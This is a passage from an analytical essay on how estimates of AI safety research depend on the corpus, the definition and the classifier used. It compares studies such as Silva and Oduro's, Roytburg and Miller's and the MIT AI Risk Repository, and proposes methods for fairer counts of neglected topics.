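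Their narrow search terms probably missed some papers, but the true number would have to be many times higher to make the topic common.

Chalkidis and Søgaard's review shows that research on the topic exists outside these conferences. In one trial of almost 1,000 consultants, those with AI assistance did better at data science tasks but worse at answering technical questions about the skills involved. A survey of 529 members of Chinese online communities found that emotional attachment was the best predictor of addiction. Neither study builds or tests a new model, which may be one reason such research appears elsewhere.

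They suggest several reasons for the gap, but admit that the list rests heavily on their own perception. One is that a violent or insulting answer is visible in a single reply, whereas dependence develops over many conversations. Another is that companies have little commercial reason to study how to make people use their products less.

Strauss and colleagues provide some evidence on the commercial explanation by comparing companies with universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with at least one author at one of five large AI companies or six American universities. A keyword search and an OpenAI language model identified 1,178 of these as safety and reliability research. They divided credit for each paper equally among its authors, so a paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

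They also searched all the papers, not just the safety ones, for words related to eight topics that matter once a system is in use.

| Topic | Academic papers | Corporate papers | Percentage classed as safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy, including false answers | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Behavior, such as flattery, persuasion and addictiveness | 16 | 6 | 38% |
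| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Audits, standards and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

According to Strauss and colleagues, these topics make up 6% of academic papers and 4% of corporate ones. None of the papers on behavior covers addiction or relationships with chatbots, which fits Chalkidis and Søgaard's result.

The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI research, so they don't show how much of safety research deals with systems in use. The last column implies only about 110 of the papers in the table are safety papers. Dividing papers among authors in the same way gives 693 safety papers in total, so about 16% of safety research would deal with systems in use, or somewhat less if some papers match several topics.

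The keywords also match papers that have little to do with risk. For example, "financial" would match an abstract on forecasting share prices. The published medical terms are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so the search could miss a paper that mentions only patients. It could also miss studies of deployed systems that use none of the topic words. When Strauss and colleagues had two language models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, between 15% and 35% dealt substantially with systems after release, though both models left many papers unclassified.

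Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives for the small amount of corporate research. Differences between topics give this some support. Misinformation appears in about 1.5% of academic papers and 0.5% of corporate ones, while accuracy, which companies have an interest in improving, appears in 0.8% of academic papers and 1.6% of corporate ones. But if incentives were the main cause, the academic share for these topics combined should be far higher than the corporate share, and it is only two percentage points higher. The academic share may be low because companies keep the records of how people use their systems, so university researchers can't study them.

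They also blame a philosophy of existential risk, which they say treats the model itself as the source of danger and has spread from companies to universities. This explanation resembles the lone-maximizer one, and their counts don't test it either.

### What the MIT repository counts

People discussing neglected AI risks often cite a different set of percentages, which come from the database described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). The database, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists the risks named in existing classifications of AI risk. The March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

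| Category in the repository | How often it appears |
|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | More than 75% of documents |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | More than 75% of documents |
| Multi-agent risks | 7% of documents |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% of documents |
| Risks that people cause intentionally after a system's release | 18% of listed risks |

These figures show which risks the frameworks list, not how much research exists on each risk. Slattery and colleagues accepted a document only if its main purpose was to propose a broad classification of risks. They excluded papers on a single category of risk, so new studies of AI-assisted fraud would not add entries to the database, but a new framework that mentions fraud in one line would.

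This explains how socioeconomic harm can appear in more than three quarters of the documents while governance and policy make up 1.3% of safety papers at conferences. Naming inequality in a list takes much less work than studying it. The documents also weren't selected at random, because more than half came from expert recommendations rather than the database search.

The 18% is the closest figure to a measure of misuse in the published summary, but it is a share of listed risks rather than documents. It would include both a criminal who uses a chatbot for fraud and a company that knowingly sells an addictive product. It leaves out deliberate harm that begins before a system's release, such as building a system to be dangerous.

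The categories also differ in size. Socioeconomic and environmental harm covers six subdomains, from job losses to the energy use of data centers, and a document needs to mention only one of them. Multi-agent risk is a single subdomain, so it is fairer to compare it with other subdomains. The average framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains, so the average subdomain appears in about a third of the documents, while multi-agent risks appear in 7%. That is about five of the 74 documents in the repository. The 74 include the report on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues.

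## The effect of corpus and definition on the answer

A topic's share of safety research depends on how many papers count as safety research. Published estimates of that total range from under 1% to about 12% of AI research.

| Safety's share | Source | Reference set | Years | What counts as safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | Toner and Acharya | Over 1.9 million papers in CSET's AI clusters | All years to about 2021 | Eight clusters on robustness, interpretability and reward learning |
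| About 2% | ETO | AI articles of all kinds with English titles and abstracts | 2018–2023 | A broad list of topics, including explainability and unwanted bias |
| 6.4% | Silva and Oduro | 20,160 papers at ten conferences | 2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems |
| 8.3% | The Tracker | 11,979 papers at ICLR and ICML | 2026 | Mainly misalignment and the most capable systems |
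| About 12% | Chalkidis and Søgaard | About 18,000 papers at machine learning and language conferences | 2025 | Keywords for harm, including misinformation and hate speech |

### Years, venues and units

Over similar periods, ETO's broad definition gives a higher share of safety research than Silva and Oduro's narrow one. ETO's average for 2018–2023 is 2%, while only 0.9% of the papers at Silva and Oduro's conferences from 2020 to 2023 were about safety. Their 6.4% is for 2025 alone. Dates also explain most of the gap between that figure and the Tracker's 8.3%, because the Tracker's share for 2025 was 6.1%. Toner and Acharya's figure is low partly because it includes decades of AI research from before most safety work existed.

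The answer also depends on which papers count as AI research. ETO reports that roughly 10% of English-language AI research, nearly 200,000 articles from 2019 to 2024, has a medical application. A hospital's test of a program that reads X-rays counts toward ETO's total but would seldom appear at a conference such as ICLR. ETO's total therefore includes much applied work whose authors had little reason to write about safety.

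The share varies by country even with one classifier and one definition. According to Semafor, ETO classified 5% of American AI papers from 2017 to 2021 as safety research, but 1% of Chinese ones.

Adding or removing a few conferences can change one field's share of papers a lot and another's hardly at all. Without the three ethics conferences, ethics falls from 6.0% to 4.2% of the papers in Silva and Oduro's 2025 data, while safety stays at 6.4%.

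Counting citations instead of articles also changes the result. The average safety article in ETO's data has 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. If safety makes up 2% of the articles, it receives about 3.5% of the citations (2% × 28 ÷ 16).

Silva and Oduro's data alone can produce almost the whole range of published estimates:

| What is counted | Share of accepted papers |
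|---|---|
| Safety, 2020 only | 0.5% |
| Safety, 2020–2025 | 3.1% |
| The same, plus papers that mention safety only as a side note | 4.6% |
| Safety, 2025 only | 6.4% |
| Safety and ethics, 2020–2025 | 9.2% |
| Safety and ethics, 2025 only | 12.4% |

The last figure is close to Chalkidis and Søgaard's 12% for the same year, but this doesn't confirm either figure, because the two studies may be counting quite different papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard's keywords cover fairness and hate speech, which Silva and Oduro count mostly as ethics. The keywords don't cover interpretability, Silva and Oduro's largest safety subdomain.

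### Roytburg and Miller's broader definition

The best way to isolate the effect of a definition is to apply two definitions to the same papers. Silva and Oduro did this with a dataset that Roytburg and Miller (2025) had collected for *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to find out whether safety and ethics researchers work together. The dataset contains 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, but it lacks the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, which were not yet in the official archives.

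The study first searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, chosen by reading surveys of the two fields. The safety list included "corrigibility", "interpretability", "jailbreaking" and "AI misuse". The ethics list included "AI governance", "algorithmic bias" and "copyright". Neither list contained "multi-agent", although the safety list had "multipolar dynamics" and "AI arms race". A paper on bargaining between two AI systems could be counted only if it used one of the listed keywords.

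About 11,800 papers matched at least one keyword. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model from Google, then classified each paper's main topic as safety, ethics or neither, based on its title and abstract. The prompt described safety as technical work to make advanced AI systems robust and reliable and ensure they behave as intended. The classification left 6,442 papers.

Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on 75 safety papers, 75 ethics papers and 75 unrelated ones. The safety keywords matched 91% of the safety papers, and the ethics keywords matched 80% of the ethics papers. Recall on other papers is probably lower, because the test papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. The false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics, so they added Gemini.

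Two people checked 120 of Gemini's decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them. The paper also reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.925 between the two people, but 0.925 is exactly 111/120, so it is apparently the raw agreement rate, uncorrected for chance. All 120 papers had passed the keyword search, so the check could not reveal relevant papers that the search had missed.

The keywords appear to have missed many relevant papers. They selected 13% of NeurIPS papers but only about 6% of those from ICLR and ICML, which publish similar research. Gemini then rejected almost half of the selected NeurIPS papers but only 2% of the ICLR ones. These rates would probably be much closer if the search had worked the same way at each conference.

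After filtering, Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers with only safety keywords, 2,959 with only ethics keywords and 609 with both. Safety papers, including the mixed ones, make up 3.4% of their corpus. This is barely more than Silva and Oduro's 3.1% for 2020–2025, although Roytburg and Miller's definition is much wider. The missing 2025 papers explain part of why the difference is so small, and low recall probably explains much of the rest.

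### Do safety and ethics researchers work together?

Roytburg and Miller linked authors who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the collection. They report that 83.1% of the links were between authors in the same category. After they removed the 400 authors with the most links, the figure rose to 90.7%.

The 83.1% figure partly follows from how Roytburg and Miller categorized authors. They based each author's category on the keywords in that author's papers, so a joint paper moves both authors toward the same category. Someone with only safety papers can't have written with someone who has only ethics papers, because their joint paper would have to be both. They compared the figure with networks in which they had shuffled the categories at random. Shuffling removes this built-in similarity between co-authors, so almost any real network would look more divided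 than the shuffled ones. Roytburg and Miller's counts also suggest a less sharp boundary, since 51% of the authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both lists.

Their other evidence of a divide is mixed. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller interpret as dependence on a few go-betweens. With shuffled categories the figure is still 53%, so most of the concentration comes from the shape of the network, not from the split between safety and ethics. Chains of at most five links connect 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics author, below the 21.5% expected by chance. But such chains connect only 15.0% of pairs with two ethics authors, so ethics researchers were slightly easier to reach from the safety side than from within their own field.

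The two fields are still separate enough that a corpus built by starting with one field's best-known authors and tracing their collaborators will miss much of the other field's work.

### The same papers under two definitions

Roytburg and Miller's collection has 5,446 papers from conferences that both studies cover, and Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of them in their own data by matching title, conference and year. They compared the earlier labels with those from the first stage of their own classification. The version of the earlier dataset they used had a separate category for explainability (making a model's decisions understandable).

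| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Safety | Ethics | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 9.6% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 18.3% | 44.5% | 18.0% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 81.1% | 4.5% | 9.6% |

The four columns on the right are Silva and Oduro's classes. Only about 510 of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller called safety research kept that label, while most of the ethics papers kept theirs.

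A large change in the definition of safety research could easily reverse a conclusion about a rare topic. Suppose 1,000 papers meet a wide definition and 10 of them are about collusion between AI systems. If 273 papers meet a narrower definition, including all 10 on collusion, the topic's share rises from 1% to 3.7%. If only 2 of the 10 are among the 273, the share falls to 0.7%.

The definitions explain only part of the disagreement. They account well for the 31% that moved to the reliability class, where Silva and Oduro deliberately put robustness and uncertainty in narrow systems. The 32% that moved to general machine learning are harder to explain. Silva and Oduro say these papers use safety vocabulary in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. If so, many of them were mistakes even under the wide definition, and Gemini should have removed them. But DeepSeek, the model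 Silva and Oduro used, may also have missed some safety research. Someone would have to read a sample of the roughly 600 papers to find out.

The stability of the ethics papers is also a little less impressive than it looks. Agreement was 96.6% at FAccT and 95.3% at AIES, another ethics conference, compared with 37.3% at NeurIPS. But Roytburg and Miller had kept over 90% of all papers from the two ethics conferences, so labeling every paper there "ethics" would have worked nearly as well. At general conferences such as NeurIPS, a classifier has to find the ethics papers among thousands of others.

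The comparison also covers only papers that Roytburg and Miller had selected. Silva and Oduro's first stage put 3,172 papers in the safety class, but only about 680 of those were among the matched papers. Some of the others appeared at NeurIPS and ICML in 2025, which the earlier collection lacked. Even if one in ten papers at those conferences was about safety, they would account for only about 860. Roytburg and Miller's filters had probably missed or rejected many of the remaining 1,600. The 27.3% therefore measures how much of the earlier safety category still counts as safety under the narrower definition, but not how much larger the field would be under the wider one.

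### Three ways to draw the line

Silva and Oduro mostly define AI safety research by the kind of system studied, as in their rule on attacks against image classifiers. Roytburg and Miller use a wider definition, based on the property researchers want a system to have, such as robustness. Silva and Oduro trace this wider definition to *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a research agenda by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.

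The third way to define safety research is by motive. When readers asked about the coverage of Riedel and Deibel's bibliography, one of the compilers called papers by Hendrycks "very borderline" under its rules. The compiler thought these papers would exist even if no research were motivated by the safety of transformative AI, and had no complaint about their quality.

Different definitions of safety research suit different questions. A company deciding whether its models are safe to release may care most about the models' properties, whatever the researchers' reasons for studying them. Motive is more relevant to whether people worried about catastrophe neglected a topic, but it is harder to infer from an abstract.

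Even the company safety frameworks behind Silva and Oduro's definition don't all cover the same risks. Silva and Oduro note that the framework of NVIDIA, a chip company, includes "unlawful discrimination at scale", and that the framework of Cohere, which develops language models, covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large group of experts, is broader than Silva and Oduro's definition because it includes systemic risks. Using its scope would add some of the societal research that conference counts leave out.

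A topic can also move from safety research into general AI research as it becomes common. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, began as a safety topic but is now a standard way to build chatbots. *A genealogy of AI safety* reports that its arXiv search for RLHF found 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. If its combined search for safety papers includes all of these, they make up almost half of the 3,813 papers that search found for 2025. Without the RLHF papers, the count would have grown about sixfold since 2021 instead of almost elevenfold.

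Neither number is the correct one. Leaving RLHF out would ignore research that affects whether models behave as people want, but including all of it would count many papers whose main aim is a more useful chatbot and shrink every other safety topic's share of the total.

### What each corpus leaves out

The Tracker has only two papers on AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. It has five on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a flaw, such as a tendency to deceive, so they can study it. Someone who saw only these counts might conclude that almost nobody works on either topic.

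Much of the missing work was probably never submitted to these conferences. AI welfare is partly a philosophical question, and philosophers have their own journals. A company that creates a deceptive model for an experiment can publish the results on its website. Giving each paper only one label may also hide some research, because a paper on a deliberately deceptive model would fit equally well under scheming and deception.

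Conference studies don't cover everything at a conference. Silva and Oduro excluded workshop papers, tracks for datasets and benchmarks, and Findings papers, which the language conferences publish outside their main programs. A new test of whether AI agents collude might well appear in a datasets and benchmarks track. Roytburg and Miller included workshops and Findings papers, which helps explain why about half of their corpus is language research, compared with 21% of Silva and Oduro's.

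*An analysis of AI-generated content*, by the program chairs of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, reports that submissions more than doubled between the workshop's second and third editions, which were seven months apart. The chairs also found that a noticeable share of the submissions resembled low-quality AI-generated text, and they could not work out what some abstracts were claiming. Counting workshop submissions without reading them would therefore overstate the growth of research. Accepted papers are a safer measure, although the chairs rejected only the clearest cases themselves and some low-quality submissions still reached the reviewers.

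Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv partly because preprints have not passed peer review, and partly because many authors post a paper there while a conference is considering it, so the same work could be counted twice. Matching titles would remove many duplicates, but authors sometimes change a title between versions. The Tracker could not retrieve the full text of 45 ICML 2026 papers for that reason.

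Forum posts and hand-made bibliographies cover some of the work that isn't presented at conferences, but they favor the community that compiles them. Riedel and Deibel found papers mainly by asking safety organizations what they had produced and by following the references in review articles. This method would probably miss an economist's paper on algorithms that fix prices. If it finds little research on collusion, that could mean safety organizations did little of it, or only that they didn't notice the work others did.

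Citation searches can miss papers from well-known groups. In the comments on *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former member of Anthropic's interpretability team suggested adding the papers on the team's website, Transformer Circuits. Corm found that the database had most of them but lacked two. The commenter attributed this to their arXiv versions having almost no citations. The database also had nothing from Distill, an online journal that published interpretability research.

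Language limits what the larger databases count. ETO's current figures show that safety articles with Chinese authors grew by 365% from 2019 to 2024, compared with 66% for American authors and 1,481% for Indian ones. ETO counts only articles with English titles and abstracts, so if Chinese researchers began publishing more of their work in English, that would also look like growth. The count could also miss whole topics, such as a large debate among Chinese legal scholars about liability for AI systems.

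Searching only titles and abstracts also misses relevant work. Silva and Oduro describe their results as a measure of what researchers in each field choose to put forward. A paper on a new training method might include a long experiment with several interacting agents that its abstract never mentions. A full-text search would find that paper, but it would also select papers that mention multi-agent systems once in a list of future work. Because the two kinds of search measure different things, a study should state which it used.

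### Whose neglect the shares measure

Critch's complaint was mainly about the people who work on alignment, many of them at a few organizations. Statistics on all safety papers at conferences cover a different and much larger group. The share of the Tracker's safety papers linked to a safety organization, training program or funder fell from 56% in 2019 to about 16% in 2026.

The size of the fall is uncertain because the 2019 figure is based on only nine papers. The 95% Wilson interval is 27% to 81% for 2019 and 14% to 18% for 2026. The Tracker also estimates that its search misses around 10% of the links. But the share fell even if its true 2019 value was at the bottom of that year's interval.

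About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers checked have a link to the safety community, so the linked and unlinked papers could differ widely in topic. For example, the Tracker's 45 papers on multi-agent safety make up 1.9% of all its safety papers. If linked researchers wrote all 45, the topic would make up about 7.5% of their papers and none of the others. If they wrote none, it would make up 0% of their papers and about 2.6% of the others. The published totals are therefore consistent both with the safety community having given this topic far more attention than other researchers did and with its having ignored the topic completely.

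The Tracker publishes its data, so someone could look up which of the 45 papers have a link. Deciding what kind of link makes someone part of the community is harder. Google DeepMind has an author on 107 of the safety papers, but the Tracker credits it as the main organization behind only 42. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers, while the next most common philanthropic funder appears in 10. A researcher may take a grant from Open Philanthropy because they share its concerns about catastrophic risk, or only because they need the money.

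Critch wrote in 2020, and the Tracker has only 35 safety papers from 2019 and 2020 combined, so its overall share mostly describes research that came after his complaint. Much of that research is by people who may never have heard of the complaint. Forum posts and the reports of safety organizations are better evidence for the period Critch was describing.

Another way to measure a group's priorities is to compare its safety research with everything else it publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) examines what share of AI companies' publications is about safety, to test a common belief in the safety community that Anthropic devotes more of its resources to safety than its competitors do. A company that publishes many safety papers could still rank low on this measure if it publishes even more on other subjects, and a company could rank high because it keeps most of its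 other research secret.

### How to make a fairer count

A fairer count would start with written definitions, published with the keywords or prompts and some borderline examples. For multi-agent safety, a good starting point would be Hammond and colleagues' rule, which excludes risks that could arise in much the same way with one system. Researchers should settle these rules before they see the totals, so that they can't adjust a definition to get the answer they expect.

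To cover the field, researchers would need several corpora. Conference papers, including workshops and benchmark tracks, would cover mainstream machine learning. Company reports and forum posts would cover much of the safety community's work. Journals in economics, law and philosophy would cover research that isn't labelled AI safety, and at least one Chinese-language database would reduce the dependence on English. Researchers should report the results for each corpus separately before combining them, and count duplicates once in the combined total.

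Each document should have separate labels for the type of system and the stated motive, instead of a single label, so that readers can see the result under both narrow and wide definitions without reclassifying everything. Silva and Oduro plan to release data that would allow part of this, since readers could add the reliability class to the safety class.

For rare topics, people should read every paper the model selects, because even a small error rate can produce most of the hits. Two readers should label the papers independently and report how often they agree. They should also read a sample of the rejected papers. Part of the sample should come from papers that contain related words, such as "bargaining" or "collusion", and part should be random, because some relevant papers will use none of those words.

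Two separate searches can also give a rough estimate of how many papers both have missed:

estimated total = papers found by search A × papers found by search B ÷ papers found by both

If one search finds 40 multi-agent papers, another finds 30, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. The two lists contain 50 different papers, so about 10 are probably missing. The estimate assumes that a paper found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. But both searches will find papers with obvious titles most easily, so the true total is likely to be higher.

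Finally, the study should report separate counts and shares for each community and year, with uncertainty intervals for the shares. A reasonable first division would be researchers linked to safety organizations, other university researchers, and company employees, and the study should publish its rules for borderline cases. To test Critch's complaint, one would look at the first group's output up to 2020. The complaints about AI research as a whole and about policy analysis would each need a separate reference set.
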